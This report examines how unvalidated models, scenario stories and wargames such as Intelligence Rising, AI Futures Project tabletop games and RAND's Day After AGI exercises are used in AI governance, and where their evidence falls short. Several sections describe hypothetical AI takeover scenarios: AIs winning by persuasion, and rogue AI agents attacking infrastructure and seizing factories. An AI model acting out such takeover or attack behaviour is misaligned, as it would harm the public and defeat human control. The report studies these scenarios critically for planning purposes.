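# Unvalidated scenario models and wargames in AI governance: uses and limits

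## What an unvalidated model is and how it can be used

An unvalidated model is a set of explicit assumptions, often written as a computer program, whose results nobody has adequately tested against reality. Military analysts, economists and climatologists have argued for decades about how far to trust such models. The same debate is now taking place in AI governance, the field concerned with the laws, company policies and international agreements that shape how artificial intelligence develops. Governments and AI companies have to plan for systems much more capable than today's before those systems exist, so they use computer models of unknown accuracy, written stories about the future, and exercises in which people act out a crisis. Advocates cite the results to argue for particular rules. Whether the results support those arguments depends on how the advocates use them.

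A *model* here is anything explicit that turns inputs into results, such as a simulated battle or a spreadsheet that takes the speed of AI research and returns a date. AI developers also call their products models, so this report calls those "AI models".

A *scenario* is a described course of events, chosen because it is plausible or instructive and not necessarily because it is the most likely. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a range attached, that events can prove wrong. *AI 2027* contains both a story about AI systems that take over AI research and, in its appendices, numerical forecasts. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, put the chance of the particular goal that the story gives its AI at maybe 10 or 20 per cent in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A story with twenty independent details, each 90 per cent likely, has about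 a 12 per cent chance of being right in all of them, so a reader who believes a story more because it is detailed is making a mistake. Such low probabilities matter less for planning than they seem to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that planners stop debating precise probabilities and work on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, particularly those for which nobody has prepared.

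In a *wargame*, players take opposing roles and their decisions change what happens next. *Adjudication* is deciding what each move leads to, by fixed rules or by a referee's judgement. A *tabletop exercise* is a discussion in which participants respond to a scripted crisis. Some tabletop exercises add opposing players, which makes them hard to distinguish from wargames. Both contain a model, even when no computer is used. If a referee rules that an export ban on chips sets a rival back by a year, that estimate comes from someone's belief about chips and rivals, and playing the game does not test that belief.

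### Verification and validation

*Verification* means checking that a program does what its designer intended. *Validation* means checking that a model represents the world accurately enough for a given use. A program with no errors can still implement an inaccurate model.

In its documentation for GATE, a model of the economic effects of AI automation, the research group Epoch AI warns of both verification and validation problems. GATE's calculations become unreliable for some parameter settings, so Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and see whether the answer jumps. This is a verification problem because the program is no longer solving its equations correctly. Epoch AI also advises users to take broad regularities from GATE and to treat its numerical predictions as much less reliable, advice that would still apply if the program had no bugs.

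*Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) quotes a similar definition of validation from a handbook of systems analysis. James Hodges, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, complained that many writers quote the definition but forget its ending, which concerns the model's use. They ask only whether the model agrees with reality, find that they cannot show that it does, and conclude that analysts must strive for something impossible. Hodges thought the ending was the useful part. If the purpose is to predict, the test is how good the predictions are. For other purposes, the test depends on the purpose, and Hodges preferred to call it "evaluation" so that "validation" would keep its strong meaning.

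Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, took a stricter view, arguing that nobody can ever establish that a model of a natural system represents the real processes. If rain would keep someone at home, finding them at home does not prove that it is raining. Similarly, when a model's output matches the data, another model may fit equally well, or two errors inside the model may be cancelling out. They also cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists compared models fitted to past data with what happened next. None of the five models had predicted it accurately. They also distrust claims that a model is adequate for its purpose. Calling a model adequate for satisfying a regulator, they object, assumes that the regulation is itself adequate.

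If validation means proof, Oreskes and colleagues are right that no model of anything outside mathematics and logic passes. The working definition requires less, and a good track record still counts under it. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, cites simulated wind tunnels and simulated nuclear explosions as very large models that succeeded enormously because experimenters could check their predictions. A model with a long record may still fail on its next prediction, as Oreskes and colleagues would insist, but it warrants more trust than a model with none. Their objection about purpose is harder to answer, because somebody has to decide what counts as accurate enough, and that person may want a particular answer.

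### Why models of advanced AI resist validation

Steven Bankes, Hodges's colleague at RAND, listed what can prevent an experimental check of a model. The experiment may be impossible to run, the historical data inadequate, or the theory too immature to predict anything. The case of interest may start from conditions that analysts can only guess at, or small errors in the inputs may grow into large errors in the results. Bankes had war in mind, since analysts cannot run a third world war repeatedly to test a model, but most of these obstacles also apply to advanced AI.

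Many of these models depend most on how fast research goes once AI systems do nearly all of it, and no country or company has completed such a period, so there are no past cases to measure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that theory cannot make up for the missing data. Developers produce AI models through automatic optimisation and can say very little about how a capability arises from the components inside, and outside researchers often lack access to an AI model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

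AI systems also change quickly. Data on how much AI helps researchers come from the models available at the time, and the relationships they show may not hold for later models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* addresses this by proposing triggers for revision. For example, planners should revisit the assumptions behind their slower scenarios if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research.

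A forecast about AI can also change what it predicts, because people react to it, whereas a hydrologist's forecast doesn't affect the groundwater. A forecast that AI will soon automate research may attract investors, who speed up the automation, or alarm a government, which slows it down. The same review notes that models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI accelerates its own development, increasingly shape expectations and investment. If a government acts on a warning and the disaster never comes, the outcome alone can't show whether the warning was wrong or the government's action worked.

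Analysts can still check parts of an unvalidated model. For example, they can measure how fast computing power grows, or time programmers with and without an AI assistant. Bankes considers such checks worthwhile but warns that people often use "valid" both as a yes-or-no verdict and as a matter of degree, and then present a few partial checks as if they showed that the whole model is valid.

### Hodges's six uses of a bad model

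Hodges deliberately chose a harsh term, *bad model*, for untested models. A bad model seems realistic enough to the analyst but has one of two faults. The first is that some data contradict it, or that it is grossly implausible in something it is supposed to represent. The second is that it is conjectural, with no data, or only equivocal data, for or against it. A model that meets this description as a whole is bad even if its components are sound. Hodges judges that most military combat models are bad in this sense. Most models of advanced AI are conjectural, and data will contradict some of them as the years they cover pass.

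Such a model has six legitimate uses, "legitimate" meaning that the reasoning from premises to conclusion is sound. Three of them need little discussion.

A bad model can still be useful for bookkeeping. DRIVE, a set of RAND programs that scheduled repairs for the US Air Force, displayed where broken and usable parts were, and managers could have used these displays while ignoring the schedules. Testing a model for this use means verifying that it reads the right numbers and summarises them correctly. A bad model can also give people a reason to record data more carefully, and the test of that use is whether the data improve.

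An unvalidated model can run part of an automatic system. For example, traffic engineers use a statistical model to control the signals that let cars onto a motorway. They need to measure whether the whole system works under conditions close to those of actual use, but nobody needs to believe that the model describes traffic faithfully. The engineers must not test the system on traffic simulated by the same model, because that would be the easiest test to pass.

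An unvalidated model can be used to train people. Some railway simulators show a zebra pattern in the side windows instead of telegraph poles, because simulated poles flicker at certain speeds and distract the trainees. A training model should be judged by whether trainees learn the intended behaviour. However, features that help with training can make a model less suitable for other purposes. At the US Army's National Training Center, visiting brigades fight a home team that is unrealistically skilled and knows the ground, so that their mistakes have consequences. A brigade may therefore lose because of the home team's advantage rather than any fault in the army's doctrine or equipment. The same caution applies to any AI wargame whose designers made the crisis worse than they expect a real one to be in order to hold the players' attention.

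AI policy leans mostly on the other three uses.

In an **a fortiori argument**, the analyst tilts the assumptions against a conclusion, shows that it still holds, and infers that it holds more strongly in reality. The standard models of spare-parts supply assumed that parts fail more predictably than decades of data show. If a flexible supply system outperforms a rigid one in these models, its advantage should be larger in reality. The combat simulation JANUS has assumptions that favor the weapons being tested, because they perform as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident. An exotic weapon that disappoints in JANUS would therefore disappoint in battle too, but a good result there doesn't show that a weapon would do well in battle.

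Hodges breaks the a fortiori argument into three claims, each with its own check. First, the favoured policy must win under the model's assumptions, which can be checked by calculation. Second, the assumptions must bound the real situation, which is a claim about the world and needs evidence from it. Third, wherever reality differs from the assumptions, the difference must help the favoured policy. Analysts like to check this last claim by moving the model's parameters towards realistic values and watching the result. This test works only if the model's only faults are wrong parameter values. If its structure is doubtful, its response to the change is doubtful too. Small models suit these arguments better, because each added parameter must also be bounded in the right direction. Hodges thought that most questions allow no a fortiori argument at all.

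A bound can support an a fortiori argument, but it loses that use once someone adjusts it into an estimate. For example, an interactive model from Epoch AI starts from a framework that gives an upper bound on the computing power that very capable AI would need. To get closer to a central estimate, Epoch AI scaled the distribution by 5/7, which puts more probability on lower requirements. The adjusted figure may well be a better guess, but it is a forecast, and the factor of 5/7 has to be justified separately.

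**Aid to thinking.** Running a bad model shows its user what the assumptions imply. Many of the implications are obvious, and most of the surprising ones turn out to be errors in the code or the data, or side effects of making a vague belief precise. A few survive inspection, but the user has still done "arithmetic, not science" until someone checks them against the world. Hodges rejects the common claim that such a model gives insight, in the sense of seeing into a situation, and writes that it "can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth."

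A model used this way should be judged by how many good ideas it yields for its cost. Hodges imagined researchers printing briefing charts with blanks for the numbers, paying a teenage nephew to fill them in, and keeping only the charts for which they could find a plausible explanation. Those charts, like the output of an expensive combat model, would be suggestions that need support from elsewhere. The comparison is unfair to a model whose assumptions encode real knowledge, as Hodges partly admits, but it is fair to a model that its builders revise whenever the output looks odd, because then the output can only agree with what they already thought.

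When a model is meant to summarise beliefs, its program must also be consistent with them, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. RAND researchers found that simple combat models in which one side withdraws at a given ratio of forces can produce very different results after tiny changes in the inputs. Each rule looked reasonable, but nobody had believed what the rules implied together.

Misusing an unvalidated model is most tempting when a decision needs a precise number. A RAND programme manager told Hodges that some decisions, such as the ratio of American to Soviet cuts in an arms treaty, need a specific figure, and that letting a model produce it does no harm if the analysts are satisfied that the figure is good. Hodges called this obfuscation because it hides the real grounds for the number. A rule that makes an AI company wait a certain number of days, or caps a certain share of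 its computing power, also needs a specific figure.

**An unvalidated model can illustrate an idea that someone is selling.** An architect's scale model shows a developer what a building will look like, and a computer model can do the same for a policy. Hodges describes a planned spreadsheet that would have shown the US Navy how spending on transporting spare parts trades off against spending on stocking them. It could have been used to persuade officers that the trade-off existed, but not to estimate how much they would save by changing it. For this use, the model only has to represent the idea and display its benefits. The seller must believe that the benefits are real and must attach a caveat. The architect's caveat would be "do not attempt to live in it", which sounds silly, but Hodges says it is the correct form. He also says that this use almost begs for dishonesty, because a buyer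 who likes the idea will want to use the numbers too.

### Predictive and exploratory modelling

Hodges considered uses individually, while Bankes divided modelling into two kinds, predictive and exploratory. In predictive modelling, analysts build one model of a system, check it against experiments, and then use it to answer questions about cases they cannot observe. In exploratory modelling, they accept that no single model is reliable enough for this, and they run many versions to learn what different assumptions imply. Bankes's journal article *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) defines exploratory modelling as using computational experiments to help people reason about systems with significant uncertainty.

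A run of an exploratory model shows that the model's assumptions lead to a particular result, whereas a run of a validated wind-tunnel program gives information about a wing. To draw a policy conclusion from an exploratory run, somebody has to build an argument in which the run is one step, and defend the other steps by other means. Bankes writes that "the argument is the central result, not the outputs of any computer program," and compares the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through details too complicated to hold in their heads but doesn't make their argument persuasive.

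Models meant for exploration should be built differently from models meant for prediction. Bankes argues that, without experiments, adding detail doesn't make a model more accurate, as people who want to predict hope it will. It produces only an illusion of realism and makes the program too slow and opaque to explore. Exploration works better with several small models, each built for one question. Sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how much the results change, becomes the main product instead of a final step. The best result is a conclusion that holds in every plausible model. A single run can also be useful, because one plausible model in which a "common sense" claim fails shows that the claim isn't certain.

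Recent writers have applied the distinction, almost unchanged, to AI and to policy simulation. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends simulating AI regulations before enacting them, to expose unintended consequences and how people adapt, but says the simulations are not predictions. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) adds that policy problems are rarely stable enough to have one correct model, because people disagree about what the problem is.

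Modellers could call a model "exploratory" simply to avoid scrutiny. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), which deals with simulated societies made of language models, warns against using the label as an "escape clause" and sets minimum standards. A pattern must persist when the random numbers change, it must not depend on how the prompts are worded, and the exercise must end in propositions that someone can test outside the simulation. Bankes's scheme also has a weakness in its reliance on "plausible" models. Nobody can run them all, so people use their judgement to pick a sample, and a conclusion that holds across the whole sample may fail in a model that nobody thought to include.

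In another RAND study, *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, Bigelow and Davis (2003) wanted analysts to be able to call a model "valid for exploratory analysis". The qualifier is accurate, but it is the part of the phrase that somebody summarising the study for a minister is most likely to drop. Hodges's practice of not calling such models "valid" therefore looks safer.

### A worked example: how long would a rule delay a milestone?

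A very small model illustrates these distinctions. Suppose that an AI milestone is 24 months of research away without help from AI, and that AI multiplies the speed of research by *s*. The milestone then arrives after 24/*s* months. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described an acceleration in which progress that used to take a year takes four months, which corresponds to *s* = 3.

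The model then adds a rule that halves the extra speed, *s* − 1. Research under the rule runs at 1 + (*s* − 1)/2 = (*s* + 1)/2, so the milestone arrives after 48/(*s* + 1) months. The delay is the difference between the arrival times with and without the rule. The last column of the table changes the model's structure so that the rule removes AI help altogether and research takes the full 24 months.

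| Speed-up *s* | Arrival without a rule (months) | Arrival if the rule halves the extra speed | Delay | Delay if the rule removes all AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 4.0 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 21.6 |

As AI helps more, the delay in the fourth column rises to a peak of about 4.1 months, when *s* is about 2.4, and then shrinks. It shrinks because the rule can at most double the arrival time, which adds little when AI makes research very fast. This is a fact about the formula. In Hodges's terms it is a suggestion from a bad model, and it gives a legislator a reason to ask whether a rule of this type would weaken just when AI research became fastest.

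The ceiling of 4.1 months is more reliable than any single row. It holds for any value of *s*, even if *s* rises as the work advances, because the rule adds at most about 0.17 of a month for each of the 24 months of unaided research. The ceiling could therefore serve in an a fortiori argument against a promise that such a rule would delay the research by a year. The argument needs two facts from outside the model: that unaided research would take no more than 24 months, and that the rule would remove no more than half of the extra speed. If unaided research would take 70 months, the ceiling rises to a year and the argument fails.

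The last column shows the effect of changing the model's structure. At *s* = 4 the delay jumps from 3.6 months to 18, and it now grows with *s*. Hodges remarked that many modellers write as though they were unsure only of their parameters, when a little questioning shows that they are unsure of the relationships too. An analyst who varied *s* carefully but never questioned the word "halves" would report a delay of between zero and four months, and the analysis would seem thorough. Comparing the columns shows that, under these assumptions and with AI at least doubling the speed of research, how completely the rule takes effect matters more than how much AI helps. This gives researchers a reason to study enforcement and evasion.

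None of the model's figures supports the claim that "this rule would delay advanced AI by 18 months". An advocate could put the 18-month figure on a slide to illustrate how a ban on AI help works, provided that the slide also gave the assumptions. To recommend the rule, the advocate would have to argue for three things that the model leaves out: that companies would obey the rule, that developers outside its reach would not build advanced AI first, and that someone would do something useful with the extra time.

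Published forecasts use the same division. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, and combines that with a multiplier for AI's help. For the step from an AI that matches the best human AI researchers to one that far exceeds them, it gives a central estimate of 19 years of human work and an 80 per cent range of 2.3 to 380 years. At a fixed multiplier of 25, which the forecast assigns to the start of that step, that range becomes about five weeks to fifteen years. The multiplier is no more certain. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI Futures Project, reports that when the forecasters rebuilt their model, the date for fully automated coding moved three to five years later, largely because they now expected less help from AI along the way.

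## Intelligence Rising: role-playing a race to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies competing to build very advanced AI. Players and a referee supply many of the steps between the assumptions and the result, so the result depends partly on who takes part. By contrast, a formula for the delay that a rule would cause always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

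The idea for the game came from a three-person role-play in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) took part. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's project page, *Intelligence Rising*. From 2018, Avin developed the game with researchers including James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

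Intelligence Rising had almost no rules at first. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes early games in which players chose their own roles and tried whatever they liked, while a facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using random numbers. One game's story ended in 2035 with 17.1 per cent unemployment, reports that someone had built human-level AI, and China preparing a small city on Mars. The games varied so much that it was hard to find patterns across them. In September 2019 a five-day workshop in Oxford produced a structured version with four fixed teams, and an online version followed in 2020.

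### How a turn works

Two of the four teams play the governments of the United States and China. The other two play an American company, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one, such as Tencent or Baidu. Each turn covers two simulated years, and a game covering ten to fourteen years takes about four hours to play.

A turn begins with negotiation. Each team then commits to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. Teams make both decisions without knowing what the others have chosen, and may keep either secret. The facilitator resolves all the moves together and describes the new state of the world.

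Every team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power, which affect whether its actions succeed. Research follows a "technology tree", a chart of which advances must come before others. The tree has two lanes, one for AI that understands language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", whose effect on society the designers compare to that of farming and the steam engine. New AI products create "concerns", harmful side effects that lower a global stability score unless somebody deals with them.

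Suppose Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI before safety research is complete, but secretly continues. In the same turn, China orders a covert cyber operation against Microsoft. The facilitator compares the cyber power scores, rolls a die and privately tells the Chinese team what it has stolen. If Microsoft later deploys radically transformative AI, another roll determines whether the system is safe, with better odds if the players have invested in safety research. An unsafe system generally leads to a bad ending for everyone.

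### What the facilitators reported

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When companies made their research public, they almost always began to race. They poached researchers from one another and left safety work until late. In most games governments joined the race by backing companies, and in a large minority they competed directly. In quite a few games the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying radically transformative AI.

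Good endings almost always involved coordination, especially between states. Players rarely agreed to slow down or to build the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one party usually broke the agreement. Some players paused development before reaching the top of the technology tree, which often helped. But no team that was ready to deploy radically transformative AI waited because of an imminent safety concern, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

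Company and national interests conflicted mainly on the American side. US companies wanted concessions such as favourable regulation in return for cooperating, and often acted without their government's knowledge. Players on the two Chinese teams tended to sit at one table and plan together, although nobody had told them to. Chinese governments often nationalised their company, while American ones more often settled for a partnership in which the company kept the final say on deployment.

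### Who played, and how the evidence was gathered

These findings come mostly from the recollections of Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who helped to design the game, ran all 43 sessions and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a documentation form for 17 of the games and written client reports for about a quarter. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any games, gave each of them the forms from their own sessions. Each then listed observations separately, and the three worked together to sort the lists into clusters. They acknowledge that their memories were not independent, because they had been exchanging lessons for years.

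The players were also unusual. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most participants worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The paper's list of client groups doesn't identify any as a government, though it labels three only as "other". RAND's Day After AGI exercises, by contrast, had government officials as players. No Intelligence Rising session took place in China.

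Gruetzemacher and colleagues give most frequencies in words such as "most" or "quite a few" and publish no game-by-game table of outcomes. No one ran the same game with one rule changed to see whether the pattern of outcomes changed. The paper also leaves out games that used the menu of AI policies introduced in 2023, so its findings describe an older version of the game.

### From races in play to races in the world

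Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) said that the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. For that to be true, we would have to learn something from the races about real companies and governments that the designers had not already put into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the rules behind most of their recurring patterns, so readers can check whether the races meet this condition.

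| Pattern in play | What the rules supplied | What players or facilitators supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | Ways to win; research that unlocks further research | Knowledge of the AI race debate; a wish to win |
| Governments react late | Companies outrun governments that do not act early; two policy actions a turn | Difficulty inventing new regulations |
| The side that is behind attacks | Power scores; an ending triggered by advanced AI | Fear that a rival's AI would end their state's independence |
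| Agreements fail | In some games, a secret invitation to each party to defect | Distrust; a willingness to deceive |
| US companies resist state control | Separate company teams; secret actions | Extra hurdles that facilitators set for US nationalisation |

The second row is the clearest case. The designers write that they built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments acted early. Governments fell behind in most games, which confirmed that this rule worked. The government teams' failure to act early is still of some interest, but a team with two actions every two years has less room to act than a real government.

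Players' published accounts of one early online game show how a scoring rule can break an agreement. The United States and China had agreed to restrain AI research. China then built up its cyber power, and under the rules a team that stayed three points ahead of every other team for a round won the game. To prevent a Chinese win, the American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's violation of the agreement so that Alphabet could develop cyber weapons. Alphabet openly pursued human-level AI instead, and China attacked it. One of the American players later remarked that one side could win or everyone could lose, but everyone could not win, and that the rules had not rewarded the team's early preference for cooperation. The facilitator also thought that dice should have decided whether Alphabet could keep its research secret, but Alphabet's move had come as a surprise.

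A race in such a game can prove little about whether real companies and governments would race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone puts the chance that they would at 60 per cent, and that the game produces a race 95 per cent of the time if they would and 90 per cent of the time if they wouldn't, because the rules push players towards one. Seeing one race should raise the estimate to only about 61 per cent. Races in all 43 games would raise it to about 94 per cent if each game were independent evidence. But the same three people helped to write the rules and refereed every game, so a mistake in the rules could produce the same misleading pattern in all 43.

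Races may well happen regardless of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to the enormous money and power that advanced AI could bring, which is a reason to expect competition. The best evidence on whether companies are racing is how they behave.

The players' refusal to delay deployment doesn't establish that real executives would also refuse. The players probably worried more about safety than a typical executive, and executives are under commercial pressure, so they might be even less willing to wait. But the players were risking only the outcome of an afternoon's game, and waiting might have meant losing it. Someone who would take that risk near the end of a game might be much more careful with a real system.

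The games provide even weaker evidence about China. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and the facilitators write that they have become more accepting of a Chinese victory in the race. But the facilitators also observed that participants, who were mostly from Europe and the United States, were less comfortable playing Chinese roles, so the portrayals are evidence of how these participants imagine the Chinese government.

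The game's technology tree has been partly checked against events. The designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, and by 2024 they found the tree surprisingly close to what had happened. This is some evidence for the tree, but not for the behaviour that the game produces. The game's companies were also large, whereas start-ups were building many of the leading AI systems.

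### The same kind of game with a different set-up

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, runs its own tabletop exercise with opposing players. One player represents the AIs and draws their goals from a range that includes goals compatible with human interests, goals that conflict with them, and mixtures. The AIs' goals can therefore differ between games, whereas many scenarios fix them, but each game still tests only one draw.

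A participant in two of these games described how they ended. In one, the US government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the more worried and competent one, while the American government and companies behaved roughly as expected, and the AIs won easily.

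The participant attributed this to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more allies, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, and could not even persuade Brazil to support a counterproposal. When China was the cautious country, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and did not fear an AI takeover. The game also began only about nine months before AI far surpassed human ability, which left China little time.

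These accounts come from one witness and cover a single play of each game. The AIs' goals may have differed between the two, and another participant thought China could have won a deal by pushing harder and earlier. A second attempt at either game might have ended differently. Still, the results show that this format can produce opposite endings, and that the organisers' set-up may determine which one occurs. Someone who attended only the first game could leave convinced that a pause would save humanity, without noticing that the organisers had included a government able to negotiate one.

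Adjudication also mattered. In these games, AIs can effectively take over by persuasion before they surpass humans at everything else, and the participant was unsure whether real AIs would be so persuasive. Another player of one of the project's games, commenting on *thoughts on ai safety megagame design*, wanted a simulation that responded accurately to creative strategies. The game master had time only for quick, improvised decisions.

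Organisers could measure how much the set-up matters by repeating a game with different players and changing one assumption at a time. Playing 20 games under each of two set-ups would take 40 sessions, nearly as many as the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran in four years. Without repeated games, nobody can tell whether China's weak position, its players' caution or the AIs' goals decided the second game.

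### The designers' defence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes", and also regard it as a way to explore plausible futures. On this view, a steep technology tree is a teaching device, like the unrealistically skilled home team at the US Army's National Training Center. The tree puts officials and executives in a crisis they might otherwise never think about, and raises issues they can investigate later. For example, teams that led the research for most of a game often lost their advantage to a last-minute theft, which is a good reason to ask how well real AI companies protect their systems. Avin and colleagues say they point out the accelerated timeline in every debriefing.

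This is a reasonable defence of the game as training, which should then be judged by whether players learn something true and useful. One aim CSER lists is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to government and corporate policy teams. A player who leaves more worried has learned what the designers intended, but playing the game is not evidence that the extra worry is justified. The facilitators write that running the games has greatly increased their own concern that a race could lead to military conflict.

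The game's effect on players remains largely unknown. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs it, mentions a planned paper on players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour in its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). CSER says that the project surveys participants before and after play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were still promising the survey results in 2025, and none appear to be public as of December 2026. Little public information is available about games in 2025 and 2026, although the charity remained active, with an income of £306,497 in the year to April 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay* entry. In a text carried by The Living Library, Google DeepMind staff say that the game has had more than 250 participants and that they have built on its example.

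Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like members of the Trump administration to play, to help them "realize that there has to be some sort of coordination" on AI development. In Hodges's terms, this would use the game to illustrate an idea that someone is selling. The 2025 paper goes further and draws policy recommendations from the games, including that governments should assess whether strict regulation is needed before there is a scientific consensus on harm, and should prepare options for nationalising AI companies at short notice. The games can show an official why a government might want such options quickly. Whether using them would make anyone safer depends on how real companies and rival governments would respond, but in the games the players and the facilitator decided those responses.

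## RAND's Day After AGI exercises with government officials

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, all the players are on the same side, advising the US President about a crisis that RAND's researchers wrote beforehand. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the definition. Some players hold or have held the kind of job they are playing, so their reactions are better evidence of how a government might behave than those of the AI specialists who filled most games of Intelligence Rising.

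RAND used the "Day After" format long before applying it to AGI. The first exercises with that name were about nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes Day After exercises from the 1990s that took senior security officials and industry representatives through an imaginary attack on information systems.

### How a session works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for the AGI version. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. The role-play is light, so someone playing the Treasury Secretary speaks for the Treasury's interests but doesn't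 have to imitate anyone who has held the post.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The players ask questions, and the facilitator then leads them through their objectives, the options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and the likely consequences, before they recommend a course of action to the President. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the group advises again. The facilitator ends by asking the players what they now think of their first recommendation. Some groups also "backcast", or work out what the government could have done earlier to prevent or soften the crisis. The designers set each crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and tell players to assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today.

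Nobody in RAND's exercises plays China, an AI company or the AI, so the second briefing follows the same script whether a group recommends mobilising forces near Taiwan or recommends caution. The sessions are tabletop exercises rather than wargames, although RAND sometimes calls them games. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an exercise with an opponent. Members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

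Because the script is fixed, players cannot find out whether their advice would have worked. But the sessions are easier to compare than games of Intelligence Rising, where each group's choices change the course of the game. They are also easy to repeat. Rich Girven of RAND, writing shortly after the first report came out, counted 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That works out at 13 or 14 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

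### What the players faced and what they asked for

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first published report, covers six sessions of a scenario about a race to AGI. Players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for direct government support. Players often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they looked for ways to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

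Players disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI itself wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct Chinese progress. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted the most aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

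These disagreements followed from what each player already believed about AGI. The sessions were therefore what Hodges called an aid to thinking, because they showed which policies go with which beliefs. Six more sessions would not show which belief is right. Predd and colleagues mostly respect this limit, since they stress two needs that people on either side of the argument about China could accept. The government needs a better understanding of advanced AI, at home and abroad, and a framework for dealing with the companies that build it.

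Robot Insurgency, which RAND published eight days later, in October 2025, covers four sessions. The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and the government cannot tell who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

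The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. They thought a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for moves to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. They thought a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Because it would be hard to prepare for war with China while cooperating with it on network defence, players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

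Smith and colleagues report that attribution, meaning working out who carried out the attack, "emerged as a key analytical need". However, their own script made the attacker's identity a mystery, and the facilitator's questions for the first turn included attribution, so the players could be expected to discuss it. The more informative result is that the possible responses excluded one another, which is a reason to care about fast attribution that was not in the script.

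Players in all four sessions also wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted the government could. Many asked for a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, infrastructure with backups, and a response plan written before any crisis. Their ideas for striking back at the AI ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous robots themselves. Some thought an emergency on this scale might call for it, while others feared people would wreck machines needed for the recovery.

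Smith and colleagues turn these requests into seven capabilities and five playbooks, or ready-made plans, that the government might develop. These include a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI and rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

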